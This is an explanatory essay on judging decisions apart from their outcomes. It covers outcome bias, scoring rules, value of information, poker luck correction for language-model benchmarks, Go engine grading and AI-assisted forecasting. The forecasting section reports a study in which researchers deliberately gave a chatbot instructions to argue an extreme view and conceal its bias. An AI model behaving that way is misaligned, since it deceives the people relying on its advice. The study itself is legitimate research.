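# Evaluating AI decision support when good decisions and good outcomes come apart

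## What makes a decision good, apart from how it turns out

AI decision support is software that gives a person information, forecasts or recommendations while the person makes the choice. Doctors use it to help diagnose patients, judges see risk scores before they set bail, and many people now ask chatbots about their plans and forecasts. People who build, buy or regulate these systems want to know whether users decide better with them than without them. To find out, they need a way to measure how good a decision is, and outcomes are an imperfect measure because they depend on luck as well as the decision.

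Decision analysts use "decision quality" to mean how good a choice was given the information available at the time, whatever happened afterwards. By this standard, driving home drunk is a bad decision even if the driver arrives safely, and a patient who dies in an operation with excellent odds may have decided well. The idea is much older than decision analysis, which dates from the 1960s. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, quote the French logician Antoine Arnauld, who complained in 1662 that people blame someone who acted wisely for bad effects that came about by chance.

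Few people dispute the distinction between a good decision and a good outcome in principle. Applying it is harder, because evaluators must define "given the information available" before they can grade a choice by it.

### The parts of a decision problem

A decision problem makes the idea of a good decision definite. It specifies the possible states of the world, a signal about them, the available actions, and a payoff for each action in each state. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, assembled a definition of this kind from statistical decision theory and the economics of information. They also include how often each signal occurs with each state, which is easy to forget. For example, a lab value doesn't help a doctor who lacks some idea of how often it occurs in ill and healthy patients.

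Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. The two possible states are ill and healthy, and the two actions are to treat or not. The signal is the patient's chart, and given what it contains, the probability of illness is 0.3. Payoffs range from 0 for leaving an ill patient untreated to 100 for leaving a healthy patient untreated. Treatment always works, but its side effects take off 20 points whether or not the patient is ill, so the payoff from treating is always 80.

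| | Ill (probability 0.3) | Healthy (probability 0.7) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Do not treat | 0 | 100 | 70 |

The expected payoff of an action is its average payoff, with each state weighted by its probability at the time of choice. Not treating has an expected payoff of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 100 = 70, and treating has one of 80, so the doctor should treat. The expected loss of a choice is the expected payoff of the best available action minus that of the action chosen, so a doctor who does not treat has an expected loss of 10.

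Yet seven patients in ten are healthy, and each of them would have finished at 100 instead of 80 if the doctor had done nothing. Treatment therefore turns out worse than doing nothing in most cases, but it is still the right choice because a sick patient gains more from it than a healthy patient loses. Over ten patients, treatment loses 20 points for each of the seven healthy ones and gains 80 for each of the three sick ones, a net gain of 100 points.

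The same calculation works for any probability of illness *p*. Not treating is worth 100 × (1 − *p*) on average, which falls below treatment's 80 once *p* passes 0.2. The doctor therefore needs to know only whether the patient's risk is above or below 0.2. This threshold depends on the payoffs, which can differ between patients, so a decision's quality can be judged only against a stated set of payoffs. For a patient who dreads the side effects so much that treatment is worth only 65, for example, not treating is the better choice at a risk of 0.3.

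Hullman and colleagues list four sources of bad decisions in problems of this form, and name the loss each one causes. A doctor may start with a wrong idea of how common the disease is (*prior loss*), misread the chart (*receiver loss*), read it correctly but change their belief too much or too little (*updating loss*), or correctly believe that the risk is 0.3 but still choose the wrong action (*optimization loss*). Misunderstanding the task can contribute to all four.

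Study participants' decisions can be judged this way only if they have enough information to find the best action, at least in principle. Hullman and colleagues checked 46 recent studies of people making decisions with AI assistance, 39 of which drew conclusions about flaws in the participants' decisions. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants a well-defined problem in at least one condition. In the other 29, participants who fell short of the researchers' standard may have reasoned well from a different understanding of the task.

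### How knowing the result changes the verdict

In the treatment example, the doctor's choice is equally good whether the patient proves ill or healthy. Baron and Hershey tested whether people who learn the result can still see that. They told people everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, including the probabilities, then added the outcome and asked them to rate the decision. If the ratings still vary with the outcome, the raters show *outcome bias*, meaning they judge a decision better or worse because of a result the decision-maker could not have known.

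In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician chose to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven matched pairs of cases, the gap averaged 0.70 points. Ratings were equal in 46.4% of the pairs, higher for the success in 44.3% and higher for the failure in 9.3%. Every student saw both versions of each case, spaced well apart, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably shrank the effect.

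The experimenters asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they had not let outcomes count, but all four had.

A second experiment, with 41 students and a scale from −30 to 30, gave the same result. The students also rated how much various arguments mattered, such as the argument that the operation might kill the patient. When a physician had made the decision, students gave more weight to the arguments against it if the outcome was bad, even though they had read about the risk of death either way. This shift did not appear for decisions by patients or decisions about medical tests, but the outcome bias did, so the shift can explain only part of the bias.

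Readers of medical stories may suspect that a real physician would know more than the story tells. The third experiment therefore used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where there is nothing more to know. Forty students judged, among other cases, a man who could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. The same students rated his decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost, with the two versions some pages apart. The gamble's result affected ratings even when he declined it. Students rated taking the safe $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

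The students might also have taken "quality of the decision" to mean quality of the result, or blamed the physician for clumsy surgery. For the fourth experiment, with 29 students, Baron and Hershey wrote instructions stating that the physician only made the decision, that hospital staff did the operating, and that the physician knew nothing beyond what the student knew. They also asked students to forecast the physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100. At the end they asked whether outcomes should count, and left out the answers of students who thought they should. The bias remained in both ratings, at 2.90 points on a 60-point range for the decision and 3.41 out of 100 for competence. These effects are small, and most pairs of competence ratings were identical, but they are hard to explain away in people who said that outcomes should not count.

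In the fifth experiment, 111 students in a class on decision making imagined that a classmate would pick a deck of cards for both of them, with $20 each if the card drawn was red. One deck was ordinary, half red and half black, and the other was a mystery deck of unknown make-up. In two of the four versions, the classmate drew first from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one. A red card from the mystery deck is a reason to stay with it and a black card is a reason to leave, so the classmate who switched after losing decided better than the one who switched after winning. But the students favored the classmate who had won. After two wins, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them in future and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 of 29 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

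Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, varied the outcome of the bypass case in a preregistered online experiment with 692 adults. Each participant read only one version, so nobody could have guessed by comparing versions that the outcome was supposed to matter. On the original scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the decision to operate 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. This gap is larger than the original one, but the two are not directly comparable because the replication used a single scenario and a different design.

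Most of Baron and Hershey's students agreed that outcomes should not count, but most of the online participants in the replication thought they should. Their average answers were above 4 on a 5-point scale, and only 44 people thought outcomes should not count. Those 44 did show the bias (1.71 against 0.96), which matches the original finding. But the great majority's ratings look less like a mistake than the consistent use of a different standard, and one might ask whether that standard is defensible.

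### When a result is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey distinguish *actor information*, which only the decider had, from *judge information*, which only the later judge has, and *joint information, which both share*. The outcome is judge information, so it cannot make the decision better or worse, but it can be a clue to actor information that the judge cannot see. Someone who knows only that a shuttle exploded after launch can reasonably begin by suspecting that somebody decided badly. Baron and Hershey tried to design their experiments so that the judge knew everything the decider knew, which is seldom true outside experiments.

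Hershey and Baron argued in 1992 that other researchers had shown that people judge by outcomes, but not that doing so is a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that this criticism rested on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of arguing from "bad decisions have bad results" and "this result was bad" to "this decision was bad". Lipshitz added that judgement by outcomes is worth studying whether or not it is a bias, which seems right. But a bad result can raise the probability that the decision was bad without proving it, so the charge of fallacy is weaker than it may appear.

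*Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin, 2016), an essay on what juries should hear, works out how much a bad outcome should change our view of a decision. Suppose there are 200 decisions, half good and half bad, and 75% of the good ones end well while 75% of the bad ones end badly. Of the 100 bad outcomes, 75 follow bad decisions. Someone who starts out thinking a decision is 50% likely to be bad, and learns only that it ended badly, should raise that to 75%. The size of the change depends on the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the outcome after a bad decision divided by its probability after a good one. Here the ratio is 75/25, or 3, so even odds become three to one.

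Wittlin's leading case is *Sherrod v. Berry*, in which a police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat. A search found no weapon. Most of the appeals judges held that this was irrelevant because the officer could not have known it. The dissenters thought it could help a jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer's account. The dissenters have the stronger argument on the logic of actor information, because the jury did not see what the officer saw, and a man without a gun is less likely to have moved as if to draw one.

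How much a single result should count depends heavily on the problem, and in the treatment example it should count for little. Suppose a hospital reviewer knows only that a doctor treated a patient who turned out to be healthy. Half the doctors there are careful and treat at a risk of 0.3, which is right. The other half are careless and treat at a risk of 0.1, which is wrong because not treating has a higher expected value, 90. A treated patient turns out to be healthy 70% of the time with the careful doctors and 90% of the time with the careless ones. The likelihood ratio is 9/7, or about 1.3, so the reviewer's suspicion that the doctor was careless should rise from 50% to 56%. A hundred patients would give much stronger evidence, since about thirty would be ill under a careful doctor and about ten under a careless one. If the reviewer can establish from the chart that the risk was 0.3,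 the result adds no evidence about whether the decision was right.

That last step assumes that the chart settles the number. *Rationality in Hindsight*, a philosophy paper by Bronfman, argues that outcomes can be evidence about a decision-maker even when the judge knows everything the decision-maker knew. Suppose a fan has read everything about a basketball star's plans and expects him to stay in Cleveland, but he leaves for Miami. The fan knows what the evidence was, but not for certain which outcome it favoured. The hypotheses that it favoured Cleveland and that it favoured Miami each give some reason to expect a different result, so the star's move supports the second over the first.

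The argument depends on the premise that one should be more confident of an event on the assumption that ideal reasoning from the evidence would favour it. A critic could object that a good reasoner needs only the facts about the star, not further facts about what they support. Bronfman responds with the example of a drug that has ruined a person's reasoning about flowers in 99% of trials. Someone who reaches a conclusion about flowers and then learns that they had taken the drug beforehand should trust the conclusion less, even though nothing about the flowers has changed.

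This seems persuasive, and it shows a limit of the simple definition of decision quality. The evidence clearly supports particular odds for a roulette wheel, but in a clinic a probability of 0.3 is a person's or a model's estimate from a chart. The main way to find out whether such estimates are reliable is to check them against the outcomes of many patients.

### Scoring a probability

A poorly chosen method for scoring probabilities against outcomes can give forecasters a reason to misreport. Suppose a forecaster believes a patient's risk of illness is 0.3, and the penalty is the distance between the reported probability and the outcome, counting illness as 1 and health as 0. Reporting 0.3 brings a penalty of 0.7 if the patient is ill and 0.3 if not, which averages 0.42 given the forecaster's belief. Reporting 0 brings a penalty of 1 if the patient is ill and none otherwise, which averages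 0.30. The forecaster therefore expects a smaller penalty for claiming to be certain that the patient is healthy than for reporting what they believe.

A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring probability forecasts under which the forecaster expects the best score by reporting what they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, which squares the distance. Lower is better. If the forecaster believes *p* and reports *q*, the expected score is

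*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecaster can't change the term *p*(1 − *p*), which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The term (*q* − *p*)² is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so reporting *p* minimizes the expected penalty. With a belief of 0.3, reporting 0.3 gives an average penalty of 0.21, and reporting 0.1 adds 0.04, for a total of 0.25.

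The guarantee holds only on average, so a less honest report can still score better in a single case by luck. When the patient is healthy, as seven in ten are, the honest report of 0.3 scores 0.09 and a report of 0.1 scores 0.01, where lower is better. For the three in ten who are ill, the honest report scores 0.49 and the other scores 0.81, which gives the honest report the better average across all ten.

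A good forecast is also different from a good decision. Suppose the true risk is 0.3 and a system reports 0.25. Its expected Brier score is 0.2125, slightly worse than the best possible score of 0.21, but 0.25 and 0.3 are both above the treatment threshold of 0.2, so a doctor who acts on either number treats the patient and nothing is lost. A report of 0.9 has a much worse expected score, 0.57, but also leads to the right treatment. A report of 0.19 is much closer to the truth and scores about 0.22, but a doctor who acts on it doesn't treat, and the patient loses 10 points. The Brier score doesn't take into account the treatment threshold, which determines which errors matter.

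An evaluator could instead score the forecast by the payoff the doctor gets from acting on it. This rule is also proper, but only weakly. Every report above 0.2 yields 80 on average and every report below it yields 70, so no report beats the honest one, but many tie with it. Statisticians call a rule *strictly proper* when the honest report has a better expected score than any other, as it does under the Brier score. The Brier score penalizes every error in belief, while the payoff score penalizes only errors that would change this particular decision. The case for the Brier score is stronger when a system will serve many doctors, whose patients have different payoffs and so different thresholds.

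### What information is worth before the choice

So far the doctor has relied only on what is already in the chart, but it is often better to find out more before deciding. The same payoffs can be used to calculate the value of information, which is the increase in expected payoff from learning something before choosing.

If the doctor could learn for certain whether the patient is ill, the 30% who are ill would get treatment, worth 80, and the 70% who are healthy would go home, worth 100. The average would be 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 100 = 94. Without that knowledge, the best average the doctor can achieve is 80. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 14 points, and no test can be worth more.

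A real test makes mistakes. Suppose that it has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it comes back positive for 90% of ill patients, and a specificity of 80%, meaning that it comes back negative for 80% of healthy ones. Out of 100 patients at a risk of 0.3:

- 41 test positive, of whom 27 are ill and 14 healthy. Their risk is now about 66%, so the doctor treats them all, for 80 points each.
- 59 test negative, of whom 3 are ill and 56 healthy. Their risk is now about 5%, so the doctor leaves them alone. The 56 get 100 points each and the 3 get nothing.

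The average score with the test is 0.41 × 80 + 0.56 × 100 = 88.8, so the test is worth 8.8 points. If the pain, expense and delay of testing take away less than that, the doctor should order it. Even when the doctor does everything right, three in every hundred patients will be ill, go untreated and end at 0, the worst possible result.

Information has value only if it could change the action. A test with 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity gives some information about the patient, but even a negative result leaves the risk at 22%, still above the treatment threshold. The doctor would treat either way, so the test has no value.

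People do not find it obvious what makes a decision good. In one case from Baron and Hershey's second experiment, a woman had a 5% chance of cancer and had agreed with her physician to treat at once only if the chance was 20% or more. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers and give a false positive in 20% of healthy women. Of 1,000 such women, 40 with cancer and 190 without would test positive, so even a positive result would raise the chance to only 17%. The X-ray could not change the treatment, and it had costs and risks of its own. Yet students gave physicians who ordered it average ratings of 11.2 when the woman had cancer and 16.8 when she did not. They gave physicians who rightly skipped it −9.3 and −1.0. The outcome affected the students' ratings, but their mistake about the value of the test affected them more.

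The final choice alone often does not reveal a mistake of this sort. A doctor who treats the patient at 0.3 may have read the chart and weighed the stakes, or may treat every patient. Process tracing records the steps that lead to a choice, such as which facts a person looked up and in what order. In a typical set-up, researchers hide each fact behind a box on a screen, and software logs every box the person opens before choosing. The log would show whether the doctor checked how common the disease is, and whether they paid for a test that could not affect the decision. But a person can open a box without understanding what is in it, so a log is better evidence of a gap in someone's search than of sound reasoning.

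### Two ways to misjudge advice from an AI system

An evaluation of AI advice can mistakenly reward luck. Suppose one system recommends treating every patient whose risk is 0.3, and a rival recommends against it. An evaluator who counts the patients for whom each recommendation turned out better will prefer the rival by seven to three, even though its advice leaves patients an average of 10 points worse off. Adding up the points is better than counting wins, but it takes many patients to become reliable. Over ten patients, the rival still finishes ahead about 15% of the time and ties another 23%.

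The other fault is rewarding agreement with the system. Researchers often report *reliance*, the share of disagreements in which a person adopts the AI's recommendation over their own first answer. A person who accepts every recommendation has perfect reliance, whether they had excellent reasons or never read the recommendations. Worse, the measure penalizes people who know something the system does not. Suppose the system has only the chart and recommends treatment, which is sound advice at a risk of 30%. The doctor has since run the better of the two tests, and it came back negative. The risk is now 5%, and not treating has an expected value of about 95, compared with 80 for treating. The doctor is right to override the system, but doing so lowers their reliance score.

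Some researchers have tried to fix this by measuring appropriate reliance. Hullman and colleagues found that one definition in use is agreeing with the AI when it is correct and disagreeing when it is not. This definition deals with blind agreement, but if "correct" means that the recommendation fitted the patient's actual condition, the person's score still depends partly on luck. Advice to treat at a risk of 0.3 then counts as incorrect for every patient who turns out to be healthy, so a doctor who has only the chart is marked wrong seven times in ten for following it. To avoid both faults, an evaluator has to compare the person's choice with the best choice available to someone with the same information, and has to determine that best choice without looking at whether the patient was ill.

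## Poker and Go: subtracting luck with the help of an engine

Researchers who build poker programs have spent about twenty years trying to separate luck from skill. Most now work on heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, in which two players each get two private cards, share up to five public ones, and bet in rounds as the cards appear. A player can bet everything at any point, so one card can decide a very large pot. Players count their winnings in multiples of the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand.

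In *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), a program played a million hands of poker against a copy of itself, and the result of a hand had a standard deviation of 13 big blinds. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that strong professionals win only about 5 big blinds per hundred hands. At that standard deviation, even 10,000 hands leave a standard error of 13 big blinds per hundred hands, more than twice the professional's edge. Reducing the error to half the edge would take about 270,000 hands.

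In 2015 a program called Claudico lost to four poker professionals by more than 9 big blinds per hundred hands, which professionals consider a huge margin. Even after 80,000 hands over seven days, the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

### Correcting a hand for luck

Burch and colleagues devised AIVAT, the action-informed value assessment tool, to evaluate poker players using fewer hands. At each chance event, such as the deal of a card, it subtracts the luck, which is the estimated value of the player's position afterwards minus its expected value beforehand. It does the same at each move by a player if the evaluator knows the probability of every move that player might make. Moves need correcting because good poker players randomize. They sometimes bluff, because opponents would soon stop calling a player who bet only on strong cards, and whether they bluff in a particular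 hand is partly luck.

Suppose a player has staked 100 chips with one card to come, and has an 80% chance of winning 100 chips and a 20% chance of losing 100. The expected gain is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. If the card is bad, the player loses 100. The luck is the result minus the expected gain, −100 − 60 = −160, and subtracting it from the result gives a corrected result of −100 + 160 = +60. If the card is good, the luck is 100 − 60 = +40 and the corrected result is again +60.

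Earlier in a hand, the evaluator has to estimate what a position is worth, and the estimate may be poor. Suppose it wrongly values the good card at +50 and the bad one at −20. The expected value is then 36, the luck is +14 or −56, and the corrected result is +86 or −44. The good card comes 80% of the time, so the corrected result still averages 60. Even if the evaluator ranked the cards backwards, with the good card at −100 and the bad one at +100, the corrected results would be +140 and −260, which also average 60 at those odds.

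The luck term is a value minus its own mean, calculated with the true probabilities, so it averages zero whatever the values are. Subtracting it therefore leaves the average score unchanged, so statisticians call the corrected score *unbiased*. Poor values only make it less precise. In the example, the two possible scores are 200 chips apart with no correction, 0 with the right values, 130 with the poor ones and 400 with the backward ones. Kim and Sandholm (2026) report a mild case of this in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*. A value model they trained on too few hands raised the standard error of a program's win rate from 8.8 to 9.9 big blinds per hundred hands.

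The full formula in the original paper is

AIVAT(*z*) = [Σ π(*z*′) *v*(*z*′)] / [Σ π(*z*′)] + Σ *k*(*z*).

Here *z* is the hand as it was when it ended and *v* is the number of chips won. The first term averages the winnings over every hand *z*′ that matches *z* except for the known player's private cards. The weight π is the probability that chance and the known player's strategy would lead to that hand. The second term adds up a correction *k* for each chance event and each move by the known player:

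*k*(*z*) = [Σₐ Σₕ π(*h*·*a*) *u*ₕ(*a*)] / [Σₕ π(*h*)] − [Σₕ π(*h*·*o*) *u*ₕ(*o*)] / [Σₕ π(*h*·*o*)].

In this line, *h* ranges over the situations the known player might have been in with other private cards, *a* ranges over the cards or moves that might have come next, and *o* is the card or move that did. The estimated value after *a* is *u*ₕ(*a*). The first fraction is therefore the expected value before the event and the second is the value after it, so *k* is the luck with its sign reversed. The worked hand has only one situation to consider, and *k* is 60 − (−100) = 160.

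Because the estimator is unbiased, players can't raise their expected score by adapting their play to it, just as forecasters can't gain by misreporting under a proper scoring rule.

In the million-hand test, where the big blind was 2 chips, correcting for the cards alone cut the standard deviation from 26 chips to 21, and the full method, AIVAT, cut it to 8.1. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so AIVAT needed slightly less than a tenth as many hands, even though its values came from a crude model that did not distinguish between most cards. Burch and colleagues also tested AIVAT on Leduc hold'em, a poker game small enough to solve. Near-perfect values removed 99.8% of the standard deviation when a program played itself, but 75% against an opponent that called or raised at random, because the values were calculated for play against a better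 opponent.

Estimates of the reduction have since grown. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) puts it at about thirtyfold for GTO Wizard, a commercial poker engine that researchers can test their programs against, although Provost and colleagues, who built the test, claim only tenfold. The best evidence comes from *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026), which directly compares the raw and corrected results of 71,439 hands played by language-model agents. The correction reduced the variance by a factor of 54 in the median run, and by 24 to 86 across all fifteen runs.

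### How language models score

Provost and colleagues had each of a range of language models play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard's engine. They know the engine's strategy but not the models', so the method corrects for the cards and the engine's moves and leaves the models' own choices in the score. Some of the results, in big blinds per hundred hands:

| Player | Raw winnings | AIVAT score | Standard error of AIVAT score |
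|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Folds every hand | −63.1 | −64.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4 | −173.1 | −136.2 | 13.1 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 beat a superhuman engine in raw winnings by several times a professional's usual margin. The scores corrected for luck show that both were lucky and were losing heavily on average. GPT-5.3 had the best corrected score of all the models but would have ranked sixth by raw winnings. The order of the top three remains uncertain because the gaps between their corrected scores are about as large as the errors in those scores. GPT-4 lost more than twice as much as it would have by folding every hand.

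Needing fewer hands also makes such tests more affordable. GPT-5.4's 5,000 hands cost $1,915 and took 636 hours of running time. If the thirtyfold figure is right, getting the same precision from raw winnings would have cost about $57,000.

Subtracting luck also makes small improvements detectable. In the *PokerSkill* tests, Li and colleagues gave models a set of rules written by expert players, with a program that selected the rules for the current situation and narrowed the choice of moves. GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 big blinds per hundred hands with a plain prompt and 5.7 with the rules. The rules alone, with no language model choosing among the permitted moves, also lost 13.2. The gain of 7.5 from adding the rules is a little over twice its standard error. With raw winnings, the standard error would have been about 18, too large to distinguish the gain from luck.

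Some researchers still judge poker models by the chips they win. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, had models play 100 games against each of several older poker programs. They used each of 50 deals twice, with the seats swapped, which cancels some of the luck of the cards. In a version of hold'em with fixed bet sizes and a big blind of 2 chips, OpenAI's o4-mini won 111 chips from one program and lost 105 to another. Even with the seats swapped, it is hard to say after 100 games how much of either result is due to skill.

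A player can also get a good AIVAT score against one opponent while playing in a way that others could exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock breaks even on average against an opponent who chooses at random, but would lose every round to anyone who noticed. Provost and colleagues point out that their benchmark does not penalize predictable play, because GTO Wizard's engine does not adapt to its opponents. They think the models' play is highly predictable. For example, GPT-5.3 re-raised before the first public cards only with its very best hands, so an opponent who knew this could tell from a re-raise that it held one of them.

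### Getting a false result from an unbiased method

Kim and Sandholm showed in May 2026 that an evaluator who chooses the value estimates after seeing the hands can reach almost any conclusion. They used 10,000 published hands from a 2019 experiment in which the program Pluribus played six-handed poker against professionals. Since they didn't have Pluribus's strategy, they corrected only for the cards, and let an optimizer adjust the values to fit the hands. One set of values had all fourteen players winning by more than 200 big blinds per hundred hands, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. For every player, they then found one set of values that made the player appear to be winning and another that made the player appear to be losing, both with overwhelming statistical significance.

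The proof that AIVAT is unbiased does not cover this, because it assumes the values are fixed before anyone sees the hands. That condition can matter a lot. Pluribus lost 7.0 big blinds per hundred hands in raw chips, with a standard error of 8.8, but its AIVAT score was +4.8, with a standard error of 2.5, so all the evidence that it outplayed the professionals comes from the correction. Kim and Sandholm say that the original analysis was sound, and they advise fixing the values before the evaluation starts. In *AV-AIVAT*, Li and colleagues show that a slightly looser rule is enough. The values can keep improving during a match, provided that those used for each hand come only from earlier hands.

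They also tested what happens when an evaluator keeps checking the score and stops as soon as it looks decisive. They simulated 2,000 players with a true advantage of zero and calculated an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every hand from the thirtieth on. For 61% of the players, the interval excluded zero at some point within 5,000 hands, so an evaluator who stopped there would have reported a difference that did not exist. Wider intervals, designed to stay valid however often the evaluator looks, largely solve this, though the more practical of the two kinds they tried still gave false alarms in 10.4% of cases, about twice the intended rate.

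### Letting the engine grade each move

AIVAT measures how well a player does on average, but it is little help in judging any one decision. In the worked hand, the corrected +60 is the value of the position the player reached. If a smaller bet would have been worth 75, staking 100 chips was a mistake that lost 15 chips in expectation, but the score of +60 doesn't reveal it. To find the mistake, the evaluator needs the value of the moves the player did not make.

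A strong engine can estimate those values, and the evaluator can then grade each move by how much lower its estimated value is than that of the engine's best move. Errors in the engine's estimates directly distort these grades, whereas errors in AIVAT's values cancel out over many hands.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, graded professional Go players in this way. Go has no cards or dice, but winning still depends partly on what the opponent gets wrong. The study covers more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. For each one, KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human, chose its own move in the same position and estimated the chance of winning after each of the two. The decision quality index is

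100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move).

If KataGo estimates a 55% chance of winning with its own move and 52% with the player's, the player scores 97%, regardless of what happens later in the game. The index is 100% minus the expected loss, which is calculated as in the earlier treatment example but with the probability of winning as the payoff and KataGo's estimates in place of the true values.

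The average quality of moves changed little from 1950 until March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. It rose sharply after that, as superhuman Go programs became available. Shin and colleagues also looked at the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in the database had played before. These new moves began to come earlier in the game, and they improved by an average of 1.11 percentage points of winning chances, compared with 0.60 for other moves. After adjustment for the player and the stage of the game, new moves were 0.61 points worse than other moves before AlphaGo and 0.09 points worse afterwards. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so a gain of 0.60 points a move adds up to roughly 18 points if the opponent plays no better than before.

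The timing strongly suggests that the programs caused the improvement, because it followed 66 years of almost no change. But the study has no record of who trained with a program, and Shin and colleagues do not settle whether playing new moves made the players better or merely accompanied their improvement.

### Where the engine's authority ends

The index removes luck, but it uses KataGo's evaluation as the standard for a good move. A player who copies KataGo's move scores 100% without having to understand it, and about 40% of the moves in the data matched KataGo's choice. The index has nearly the same flaw as a measure that rewards agreement with a system. Scoring people by how well their clicks match an optimal strategy's raises the same concern.

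Shin and colleagues checked whether players had simply memorized the programs' moves. The rise after 2016 remained when they excluded every move that matched KataGo's. It also appeared in moves 21 to 50, by which point nearly every game has reached a position not seen earlier in the database, and in replies to opponents who had just played a move other than KataGo's choice. Memorized sequences would be of little use in either case, so the players had evidently learned something more general.

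These checks can't show that what the players learned was right, because KataGo graded those moves too. If programs like KataGo all overrate some style of opening and players pick it up from them, the players' index would rise in all three checks. A fixed opponent, like the kind used in poker, could help distinguish real improvement from a copied mistake. Players who had trained with programs and players who had not would each face it many times, and the two groups would be compared only on wins.

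The best reason to trust the index is KataGo's strength. A program that reliably beats the best professionals must usually evaluate positions better than they do, and the rules of Go determine who won independently of the program's evaluations. When it rates a professional's move well below its own, the professional's move is probably worse. This seems enough to trust the index for a change as large as the one after 2016, across millions of moves.

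The defence is weaker for single moves. Winning games shows that a program's choices are good on the whole, but its estimate for one position can still be wrong by more than the half-point differences in this study. Its win rates also describe games that continue as the program predicts. A human may do better with a simpler position that they know how to play, even if KataGo rates it slightly lower.

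Using an engine to subtract luck doesn't work at all when nobody can establish the engine's strength independently. A medical program can't learn which treatments work by playing a million games against itself, and patients disagree about what counts as a good outcome. Even a very strong engine shouldn't be used to score people who took its advice, because they would get full marks for copying its mistakes.

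## Forecasting with a chatbot: what scoring rules can and cannot show

Forecasting is one of the easier areas in which to test whether AI advice helps people. Researchers have no tool for calculating the true probability of an event next month, but they will eventually learn whether it happened. Neither the person nor the chatbot can look up the answer in advance or prepare by copying an expert's solution.

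### An experiment with good and bad assistants

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, ran such a test in November 2023 with 991 people recruited online. The participants forecast six quantities for the end of December, such as the number of commercial flights in operation worldwide. Each person could consult one of three chatbots, which looked the same on screen:

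- The superforecaster assistant was GPT-4-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models. Its instructions came from the habits of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. They told it to start from how often similar things had happened, to break problems into parts and to state its uncertainty.
- The biased assistant was the same model with instructions to ignore past frequencies, adopt an extreme position, argue only for that position and conceal the bias.
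- The control was DaVinci-003, a much weaker model, with instructions to give no forecasts at all.

Participants gave one number for each question, and their error was the distance between that number and the true value. Schoenegger and colleagues limited the influence of the most extreme errors, then divided each error by the standard deviation in the control group so that they could average across questions. Lower is better:

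| Quantity | Superforecaster assistant | Biased assistant | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Bitcoin network's hash rate | 2.10 | 1.47 | 1.99 |
| Commercial flights | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| New AI papers | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Dollar–ruble exchange rate | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Average of all six | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
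| Average without the hash rate | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

Compared with the control, the superforecaster assistant reduced the average error by 24% and the biased assistant reduced it by 28%. The difference between the two assistants was not statistically significant, but most readers would have expected the biased one to make forecasts worse.

The question about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the network's computing power, strongly affected this result. Many people in the superforecaster and control groups gave answers that were far too low, perhaps because they confused the hash rate with the price of a bitcoin in dollars. The median answer in the biased group was five orders of magnitude higher and closer to the truth. Without this question, the superforecaster assistant reduced the error by 41% and the biased one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues had not planned to leave the question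 out, and they say the difference between the assistants needs replication.

They also tested the median forecast of each group, since a crowd's median is often more accurate than most of its members' forecasts. Across all six questions, the biased group's medians had the lowest average error, at 0.41, against 0.52 for the superforecaster group and 0.55 for the control group. Without the hash rate question, they had the highest, at 0.28, against 0.11 and 0.15.

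### Better reasoning, more effort or luck

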